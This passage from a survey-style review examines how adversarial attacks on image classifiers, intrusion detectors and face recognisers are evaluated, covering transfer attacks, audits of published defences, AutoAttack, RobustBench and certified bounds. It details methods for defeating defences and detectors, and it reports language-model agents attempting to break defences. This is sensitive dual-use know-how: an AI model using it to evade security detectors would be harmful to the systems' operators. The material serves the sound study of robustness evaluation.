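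Jiang and Chen warn that leaving input diversity on can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is, but they have less evidence for defended targets than for undefended ones. On CIFAR-10, input diversity weakened attacks from one robust surrogate by 6.8 points against an undefended target but made almost no difference against a defended one. On CIFAR-100, the whole effect was within 1.5 points of zero.

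### *Defense That Attacks* and the size of the budget

Adversarial training may make a network a better surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures and compared them with the ordinary versions. For the transfer tests, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They attacked 2,000 images with MIG, a momentum method, using a budget of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy. The clean figures are averages of the paper's results for each network.

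| Targets | Clean accuracy | Attacked from ordinary surrogates | Attacked from adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target more than ordinary surrogates did. They left adversarially trained targets at 13.2% accuracy and ordinary targets at 26.6%, which Awad and colleagues interpret as a sign that adversarially trained networks share a weakness. But much of that difference existed before the attack, since accuracy fell by about 51 points for the adversarially trained targets and 52 points for the ordinary ones. The stronger evidence for a shared weakness is that ordinary surrogates lowered the adversarially trained targets' accuracy by only 16 points.

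Closely related architectures were an exception. Images made on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced the ordinary DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, while images made on the adversarially trained DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%. Images from the ordinary network were also more effective between two EfficientNets and between two vision transformers.

The budget of 16/255 is four times the one Fenaux and colleagues used on ImageNet. It is also eight times the 2/255 that Awad and colleagues trained their networks for, so the transfer attack tested these networks far outside their training range. A direct attack by projected gradient descent at only 4/255 left the eight trained targets with 11% to 19% accuracy, so the transfer attack needed about four times the budget to do similar damage.

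Differences in budget may also explain why the two studies disagree about undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained surrogates work better against these targets, while Fenaux and colleagues found that they work much worse. Jiang and Chen attacked an undefended Swin-B network at 16/255, using versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training budget.

| Surrogate's training budget | Success rate against Swin-B |
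|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 41.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.2% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% |

The advantage of adversarially training the surrogate is largest when the attack's budget is many times the surrogate's training budget, and it almost disappears when the ratio is two. RobustBench tests its networks at the same budgets that Fenaux and colleagues gave the attacker, so the ratio in their experiments was probably close to one. Jiang and Chen's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 also fit this explanation, with success rates of 25% to 29% from two robust surrogates and 84% from an ordinary one. No one has varied both budgets in a single experiment, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

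Wang and colleagues also object to 16/255, arguing that such a large perturbation can spoil the picture for any network, whether or not the networks share a weakness. From an undefended ResNet-50, OPS fooled other undefended networks on 71.9% of images at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label at the larger budget, its success rate was 11.7%. Plain projected gradient descent rose from 6.2% to 78.5% at 16/255 when they replaced the undefended ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained Swin-B. Comparing that 78.5% with the OPS results from ResNet-50 would make projected gradient descent look like the stronger attack, when the advantage came from the surrogate network.

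### An average over nine defended targets

Transfer papers often combine several defences into one average. *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 69.0% over nine defended settings for its attack, FRO, which averages gradients over copies of the image with stretched regions and a tilted perspective. The attack used an undefended Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. The paper compares FRO with five older attacks, including SIA and OPS.

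| Defended target | FRO | SIA | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training, three networks | 96.2% | 90.9% | 86.5% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training, four networks | 93.3% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 89.7% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Liao and colleagues' denoiser | 92.3% | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| NRP purifier before ResNet-18 | 81.7% | 76.1% | 78.9% |
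| NRP purifier before a vision transformer | 41.4% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DiffPure | 47.6% | 28.6% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial training | 43.0% | 37.8% | 41.6% |
| Randomised smoothing | 35.8% | 27.4% | 36.0% |

FRO averages 69.0% overall, but no single target scored near that figure. It averages 91% on the first five rows and 42% on the last four. The first four defences date from 2017, and direct attacks had already broken or severely weakened them. Adding another ensemble-trained network to the panel would raise the average without making the attack better against newer defences.

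The ranking also depends on the mix of targets. SIA beats OPS on the first four rows and loses on the other five, so their averages of 61.1% and 62.1% mostly reflect how many targets of each kind Liu and colleagues chose.

An attack's score against a defence can depend heavily on the classifier behind it. FRO's scores in the two rows for NRP, a neural network trained to remove perturbations, differ by 40 points. Without any purifier, FRO fooled ResNet-18 on 94.4% of images and the vision transformer on 61.0%, a gap of 33 points, so most of the difference between the two rows existed before the purifier was added.

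Mistakes on clean images may account for much of the score on the adversarially trained target, where all six attacks score between 37.8% and 43.0%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern for attacks computed on four surrogates at once. An attack called Ghost fooled an undefended Swin network on only 9.9% of images, compared with 65.3% for the baseline attack, but the two scored 41.6% and 43.4% on an adversarially trained network. The much weaker attack probably did almost as well there because both scores include clean errors.

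### What a transfer result proves about the target

A successful transfer within the budget is as much proof that the target is vulnerable as a successful direct attack. The measured fooling ratio is again a lower bound on the true ratio, even if the target's own gradients are useless. Wang and colleagues use only images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly when clean, so that ordinary mistakes aren't counted as successful attacks.

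We learn much less about the target from a failed transfer than from a successful one. VNI-FGSM added 3.4 points to the error of the 66 defended CIFAR-10 networks in one case and 17.2 points in another, although the networks were the same. An attack through a well-matched surrogate can also miss most of the inputs that fool the target. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, Wang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Swin-B, and 13.6% of the resulting images fooled an adversarially trained vision transformer. A direct attack on the transformer fooled it on 42.0% of images. They suggest dividing the transfer rate by the direct rate, which gives 32% here. This ratio distinguishes a poor transfer from a robust target, but only someone with full access to the target can compute it.

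Software settings also affect the success rate. Jiang and Chen ran nominally the same attack from the same surrogate against the same target in two libraries and got success rates of 68.6% and 42.2%. The libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preparation. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the attack, networks and budget have the same names.

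Fenaux and colleagues studied how much not knowing whether the target is defended hinders an attacker, and so protects the defender. They modelled the choice of surrogate and target as a game and calculated how much the attacker would gain from knowing. The attacker gained in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but by no more than 1.04 percentage points. The gain is small because a defended surrogate is usually the best choice even without that knowledge. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the best strategy for an attacker who doesn't know is to use a defended surrogate 95% of the time.

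### Network intrusion detection

The same problems arise outside image classification. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, trained fifteen detectors to label records of network traffic as "Normal" or "Attack". Eight adversarial attacks, run on one of these detectors, an undefended neural network that served as the surrogate, altered malicious records to pass as normal. The altered records fooled the fifteen detectors with an average success rate of 0.56. After adversarial training, the average was 0.25.

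Alatawi describes this as a reduction of 44.46%, but the fall from 0.56 to 0.25 is a reduction of about 55%. The published figure is probably the share of the original success rate that remained, which is about 45%.

The paper's abstract starts from a different average, 0.41, but the detectors' recall (the share of malicious records they catch) supports 0.56. The test set contained 230,879 ordinary attack records and 205,224 altered ones. On average, the detectors caught 87% of the ordinary records and 67% of both groups combined, so they must have caught about 44% of the altered records and missed about 56%.

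As a defence, Alatawi gave the detectors a third label, "Adversarial", for altered records. An attack succeeds only if the detector labels the record "Normal". Suppose a detector labels 25 of 100 altered attack records "Normal", 15 "Attack" and 60 "Adversarial". Alatawi's rule gives a success rate of 25%, while counting every label other than "Attack" as a success would give 85%. The rule is sensible because both "Attack" and "Adversarial" raise an alarm, and it avoids inflating the attack's score as the extra class did for AdvFoolGen. The success rate doesn't count false alarms, such as harmless traffic labelled "Adversarial".

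The third label also lets a detector succeed by recognising traces of the attack software. These traces seem to be strong, because a second classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which of the eight attacks had produced a record. The training and test records came from the same eight attacks on the same undefended surrogate, so the test is close to a replay. No attacker computed new records on a retrained surrogate, the change that helped most attacks on defended image classifiers.

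The defence also changed the ranking of the attacks, which the average doesn't show. Before the defence, projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method were among the three most successful attacks. Afterwards their success rates were 0.05 and 0.03, while ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries, still reached 0.44 and an $L_\infty$ version of Carlini-Wagner 0.39. Alatawi's final system, an adversarially trained ensemble, cut the average success rate to 0.03, with ZOO at 0.27 and the other seven attacks at zero.

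An attack left out of the training set might succeed much more often. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested this on five detectors of faked images. After the detectors were trained on fast gradient sign images, that attack succeeded at most 1.4% of the time, but projected gradient descent succeeded up to 72.0% of the time. Alatawi's attacks also changed the numerical features of each record directly, without checking that real network traffic could produce those values, so some of the successful records may be impossible to send.

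## Audits of published defences and tests of the attack itself

Researchers who propose a defence usually also choose the attack that tests it, and a failed attack gives them the result they hoped for. In an audit, other researchers take the published network and look for a stronger attack within the same budget. The network stays the same, so any further loss of accuracy comes from adversarial images that the first attack missed. This further loss is a lower bound on the network's obscurity to the original attack.

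### Thirteen defences re-examined

Advice to use adaptive attacks spread quickly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the inventors had run adaptive tests, but the new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to cover different ideas before they knew the results, and they reported all of them, so the sample, though not random, was not a selection of known failures.

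The audit needed no new techniques, and its attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake was to take an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence and reuse it without fitting it to the new defence.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps and the gradient at one point doesn't predict the loss nearby. The inventors reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 for an adversarially trained version, but they had tested it only with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% after 100 steps. Adversarial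 training alone gives far higher accuracy under attack, so adding k-winners-take-all had weakened the protection from adversarial training, as adding thermometer encoding did.

The published results for a defence based on error-correcting codes showed that the attack used to test it was too weak. The defence uses many classifiers, each of which answers one yes-or-no question about the picture, and chooses the label whose code best matches the answers. The paper reported 57% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, and cited the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that the gradients were sound. But its plot still showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to make every picture the same grey. An attack that did this would reduce accuracy to at most 10%, because there were ten equally common classes.

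The cause was a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable steps and changed the loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they then targeted each of the nine wrong labels, with five random starts per label, and kept any image that fooled the network at any step of the attack.

Another of the thirteen defences, the robust sparse Fourier transform, compresses a picture to its strongest frequency components before classifying it. Its inventors tested it only by replaying adversarial images made for the undefended classifier, which mostly labelled them correctly after compression. They claimed more than 75% accuracy on MNIST against changes to 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to alter which digit people see. When Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack through the compression,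 it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels. The same attack needs about 15 on an undefended network, so the compression added no robustness.

A fourth defence tried to detect adversarial images from the traces that standard attacks leave. Projected gradient descent makes the network unusually confident, while Carlini-Wagner images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes their label. The inventors reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made each adversarial image produce the same output scores, averaged over the noise, as an ordinary image from another class. These images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them. Extra classes trained on stored adversarial images, such as those in the AdvFoolGen and network intrusion experiments, may well have the same weakness.

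### AutoAttack

An audit by hand takes expert time, so few defences get one. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed many bad evaluations on poorly tuned attacks and a lack of variety among them. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds.

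| Component | How it searches | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Projected gradient descent with an automatic step size | Gradients |
| APGD with the logit-ratio loss | The same search, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | Gradients |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that gives the image another label | Gradients |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries | Output scores only |

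APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. This removes the need to choose a step size by hand, a common source of failure.

The logit-ratio loss addresses a different problem. Let $z_j$ be the network's score for label $j$ before it converts the scores to probabilities, and let $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ be the three highest scores. The basic form of the loss is

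$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Suppose the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 4 and 2. The logit-ratio loss is $-6/8 = -0.75$. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the predicted labels nor this loss, but the correct label's probability then rounds to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, accuracy was 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack and 41.2% under the logit-ratio attack.

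Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that always give the same output for the same input. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used 180 random starts of 200 steps each. Some small drops may have occurred because a few of the original evaluations used only part of the test set, or because Croce and Hein had to retrain some networks themselves, but neither is likely to explain a drop of 30 points.

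Every component did badly on at least one network. On one, accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under two of the others. FAB did not fool a k-winners-take-all network on any image, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did best on that network.

AutoAttack is less reliable on unusual defences. For networks with substantial randomness, Croce and Hein had to average 20 gradients per step and drop FAB, because its images lie so near the decision boundary that a small random change can stop them from fooling the network. The attacks with averaged gradients still lowered one classifier's accuracy from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. On the k-winners-take-all network, all four attacks together reduced accuracy to 18.5%. RobustBench now lists 7.4% for that network, mainly because evaluators ran Square Attack from 30 fresh starts. Tramèr and colleagues used an averaged-gradient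 attack to reduce a similar network's accuracy to almost zero. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, which fits Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

### The RobustBench leaders

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, starting from AutoAttack. Copies of its lists from April 2026 show these leaders for an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

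| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The CIFAR-10 list had probably not changed by July, when *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 networks published between 2018 and 2024, the same number as in the April copy. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network ranks 79th, with 44.04%. Adversarial training has therefore improved a great deal at this budget, partly because newer networks are larger and train on many more images. The top-ranked network used 300 million synthetic images.

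MeanSparse is an operation added to a trained network. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to improve the leading network on each of two datasets by about two points. An attack that replaced the operation with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient eliminated the gain on both datasets, and the networks with MeanSparse now rank second. The comparison is still slightly unequal because the modified networks received most of the extra testing.

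Another entry's robust accuracy dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators attacked it with adversarial images made on the network it was built from. Attackers rarely find a better surrogate than a target's source network, and this transfer attack exposed weaknesses that AutoAttack had missed.

RobustBench doesn't admit networks that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. This rule excludes diffusion purifiers, so the ranking can't be used to compare them with adversarial training. The organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, partly to stop people from fitting new defences to AutoAttack.

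### Language-model agents as auditors

If an AI agent could design adaptive attacks, audits would no longer depend on a few specialists. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the paper and code for a defence and asked for images that defeat it. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching examples but only 13% of the real defences. Another agent had the best result on the real defences, 21%, but broke only 54% of the teaching examples, so results on the teaching examples did not predict which agent would do better on real defences.

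Adding a published attack on the defence to the agents' instructions did not significantly help, which suggests that the agents struggled more with the code than with the idea behind the attack. These scores date from March 2025, and agents have since become far better at research programming, so the scores don't show what current agents can do.

While building the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitably varied defence papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each they could run the defences from only 46. Outdated software and missing instructions caused most of the failures. Human auditors face the same problem, so audits mainly cover defences whose code still works, and nobody knows whether the others would do better or worse.

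### Fixed attacks in privacy research

Researchers studying model inversion have repeated the error of testing new defences with an old attack. In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to recover the appearance of people in a face recogniser's training data. The attacker adjusts the input of an image generator until the recogniser confidently identifies the generated face as a chosen person. A separate classifier then tests whether the face is recognisable as that person, and the share of successes measures how much the recogniser leaks.

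Defence papers often use one such attack with its published settings, even when the defence disrupts the gradients the attack follows. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) replaced the attack's loss with one of two alternatives and took steps ten times as large. The table shows leakage for recognisers trained on FaceScrub, a set of face photographs.

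| Recogniser | Standard attack | Strongest of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

NegLS looked like the best of these defences under the standard attack, but it leaked more than TL-DMI under the stronger ones. Its advantage over no defence shrank from 72 points to 28. The undefended recogniser also leaked more under the stronger attacks, so leaving out its results would make NegLS's remaining benefit look smaller than it is.

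The result also depends on which model judges the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues used two judges to score the same set of reconstructions from an adversarially trained recogniser. An ordinary judge recognised 43.0% of the faces, and an adversarially trained judge recognised 90.1%. Neither judge is a substitute for asking people whether they recognise the face.

### Warning signs of a weak attack

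Evaluators can often tell that an attack is failing before anyone finds a better one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists results that an attack could not produce if it found every fooling point:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success even with an unlimited budget.
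- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries, finds adversarial images that the gradient attack misses.

The paper adds a fifth sign, a success rate that stays flat as the budget grows. This sign is less conclusive, because the true fooling ratio can level off over some range of budgets.

These checks take little effort and catch many problems. Seven of the nine defences that the paper examined from one 2018 conference relied on masked gradients, and its attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. Judging by the inventors' own plot, the error-correcting codes would have failed the unlimited-budget check.

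The absence of warning signs is much weaker evidence. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning in the evaluation of the detector that was reported to catch 71.4% of attacks, yet their own attack evaded it every time. A network can also have sound gradients but little robustness. Cascade adversarial training adds stored images from an earlier network to the training set and then uses one-step adversarial training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found no masked gradients in this defence, but accuracy under attack was only 15% at a budget of 0.015, about half the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

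### Planting adversarial examples

A more direct check is to attack a network that certainly has an adversarial example for every test image. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, showed how to build one from almost any defended classifier. They keep all the layers except the last, written $f^*$, and do the following for each test image $x$:

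1. Draw random points well inside the budget $\epsilon$ around $x$, and other random points exactly at distance $\epsilon$.
2. Train a new final layer $g$ that gives the inner points, including $x$ itself, one label and the outer points another.
3. Skip the image if $g$ cannot separate the two groups perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier $h = g \circ f^*$, starting from $x$.

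Every outer point is an adversarial example for $x$ by construction. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also rescale the new layer's outputs to the range of the old layer's outputs, so that the attack uses similar gradients.

The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed the test. One attack's score, the share of images for which it found an adversarial example, was only 4%. The attack's code had left part of the network in training mode, so the network changed during the attack. Fixing this and using 75 steps instead of 20 raised the score to 100% and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. Another attack had ignored the defence's detector. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector raised the score to 99% and cut accuracy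 from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, which corrected some of the network's mistakes. The test cannot catch this because the new classifier is always right about the unaltered image. In the other, the test was too easy, since random guessing found an adversarial example more than 75% of the time.

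Moving the new decision boundary closer to the outer points makes the test harder, because it leaves less room for adversarial examples. For one defence, the harder test separated an attack that left 0.71% robust accuracy from two that left 8.16% and 32.32%; only the first still had a perfect score. If the test is too hard, however, even a good attack fails it. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest setting, easing it until the attack finds nearly every example, and then checking that random guessing with the same number of tries does much worse.

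Passing the test is necessary but doesn't prove that an attack can find natural adversarial examples, which may be harder to reach than planted ones. An attack that fails can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks broke their defences but failed the test, so stronger attacks may exist against those defences.

The test could also help explain why the fooling ratio falls after retraining. If an attack scored 99% on the original network and 60% on the retrained one at equal difficulty, the fooling ratio probably fell partly because the attack searched less effectively on the retrained network. Zimmermann and colleagues did not use the test this way, and the scores would not convert directly into the number of images the attack missed.

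### Many budgets and many attacks

Comparing networks at a single budget can also mislead. A smallest-change attack returns a distance for each image, so one run gives the fooling ratio at every budget. Scionis and colleagues plotted this ratio against the budget for 30 defended networks and found that many of the curves cross. Under the $L_2$ distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. The ranking also depended on the distance used. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under $L_\infty$, the distance it was trained for, was in the bottom half under the other three.

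To make the curves more accurate, they combined three or four smallest-change attacks for each distance and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. They repeatedly gave more queries (forward or backward passes through the network) to whichever attack improved the combined result most per extra query. With 12,000 queries per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 of 13 new networks under $L_2$ and on 10 of 13 under $L_\infty$. At the single standard $L_\infty$ budget, AutoAttack was ahead on eight of the 13, but the average difference was only 0.2 points.

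More computation can only lower a robust-accuracy curve, so evaluators can save time by starting with a quick test. If that test already puts a new defence below the fully tested curve of an older one at every budget, a full test cannot reverse the ranking. A defence that looks better after a quick test still needs the full one. All the attacks in the combination use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the combination does not fairly test defences that mask gradients.

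An attack's path can also reveal problems. When Tramèr and colleagues ran projected gradient descent on k-winners-take-all for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. A smooth path is less informative. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compared two small networks trained to withstand budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. At a budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%, but their average loss curves looked similar. Durgule reports that the number of steps before the label changed separated the networks better.

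That comparison is flawed because the loss curves and step counts came from attacks with a budget of 0.1. The networks had similar robust accuracies at that budget, 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar loss curves. The experiment does show that behaviour at one budget can be a poor guide to robustness at another.

### Certified bounds

Attacks bound the true fooling ratio only from below, and an upper bound requires a proof. For some networks, a verification program can certify that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a particular image. Let $A_{\text{attack}}$ be the accuracy under an attack and $A_{\text{cert}}$ the share of images that the network classifies correctly with such a certificate. The true worst-case error $E^*$ then satisfies

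$$1 - A_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; E^* \;\le\; 1 - A_{\text{cert}} .$$

Croce and Hein report both figures for an MNIST network, and RobustBench reports both for a CIFAR-10 network.

| Network and $L_\infty$ budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified | True worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.96% | 93.32% | 6.04–6.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% | 67.36–67.76% |

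AutoAttack missed at most 0.64 points of error on the first network and 0.40 on the second. Attacks alone could not establish these limits. But the certified CIFAR-10 network misclassifies more than half of all clean pictures. The RobustBench leader is far more accurate both with and without an attack, but its list entry gives no certificate, so the attack results show only that its true error is at least 26.29%.

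### A protocol for matched reattacks

The following protocol, which is not a published standard, combines the controls in these studies and in the retraining experiments. It is for evaluators who want to compare several attacks by what still works after a defence is applied.

The evaluator uses the same distance measure and budget for every attack. For attacks that search for the smallest change, the evaluator counts only perturbations within the budget and reports results at several budgets. If an attack has no limit, as with AdvFoolGen, the evaluator either sets one or compares the attack only with others that may also make large visible changes.

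The evaluator then trains three kinds of network from the same starting point: the original, a control that receives extra training on clean images only, and a separate defended network for each attack, retrained on that attack's images. The control trains for as many steps as the defended networks, and each defended network gets the same number of adversarial images. Without the control, the evaluator would credit the adversarial images with shifts in the decision boundary that any further training causes. Repeating the training with different random starting values shows how much the results vary by chance.

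The evaluator counts successes the same way for every attack. A simple method is to use only test images that all the networks classify correctly when clean, and to count an attack as successful if it makes the label wrong. If the defence adds a class for adversarial images, the evaluator tests every attack on networks with such a class and reports detected images separately from correctly labelled ones.

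The evaluator measures replay, rerun, adaptive and transfer attacks on each network. To rerun a generator, the evaluator retrains it on the defended network. If one attack is allowed to change its settings between the stored images and the test, the others are too. The evaluator also reports how much computation each attack used and how it scored on planted examples.

The figures below are invented to show how the results for one attack might look at one budget.

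| Network | Replay | Rerun | Adaptive | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% | 96% | 40% |
| Control, extra clean training | 60% | 94% | 96% | 38% |
| Retrained on stored images | 10% | 70% | 90% | 35% |

The replay result falls by 85 percentage points, from 95% to 10%, but the control also falls by 35, so retraining on adversarial images accounts for only the other 50. The rerun falls by 25 percentage points. The adaptive attack still fools the retrained network on 90% of images, and the true ratio on the original network cannot exceed 100%, so the defence removed fooling points for at most 10% of the images. Reporting only the replay would therefore overstate the defence's effect.
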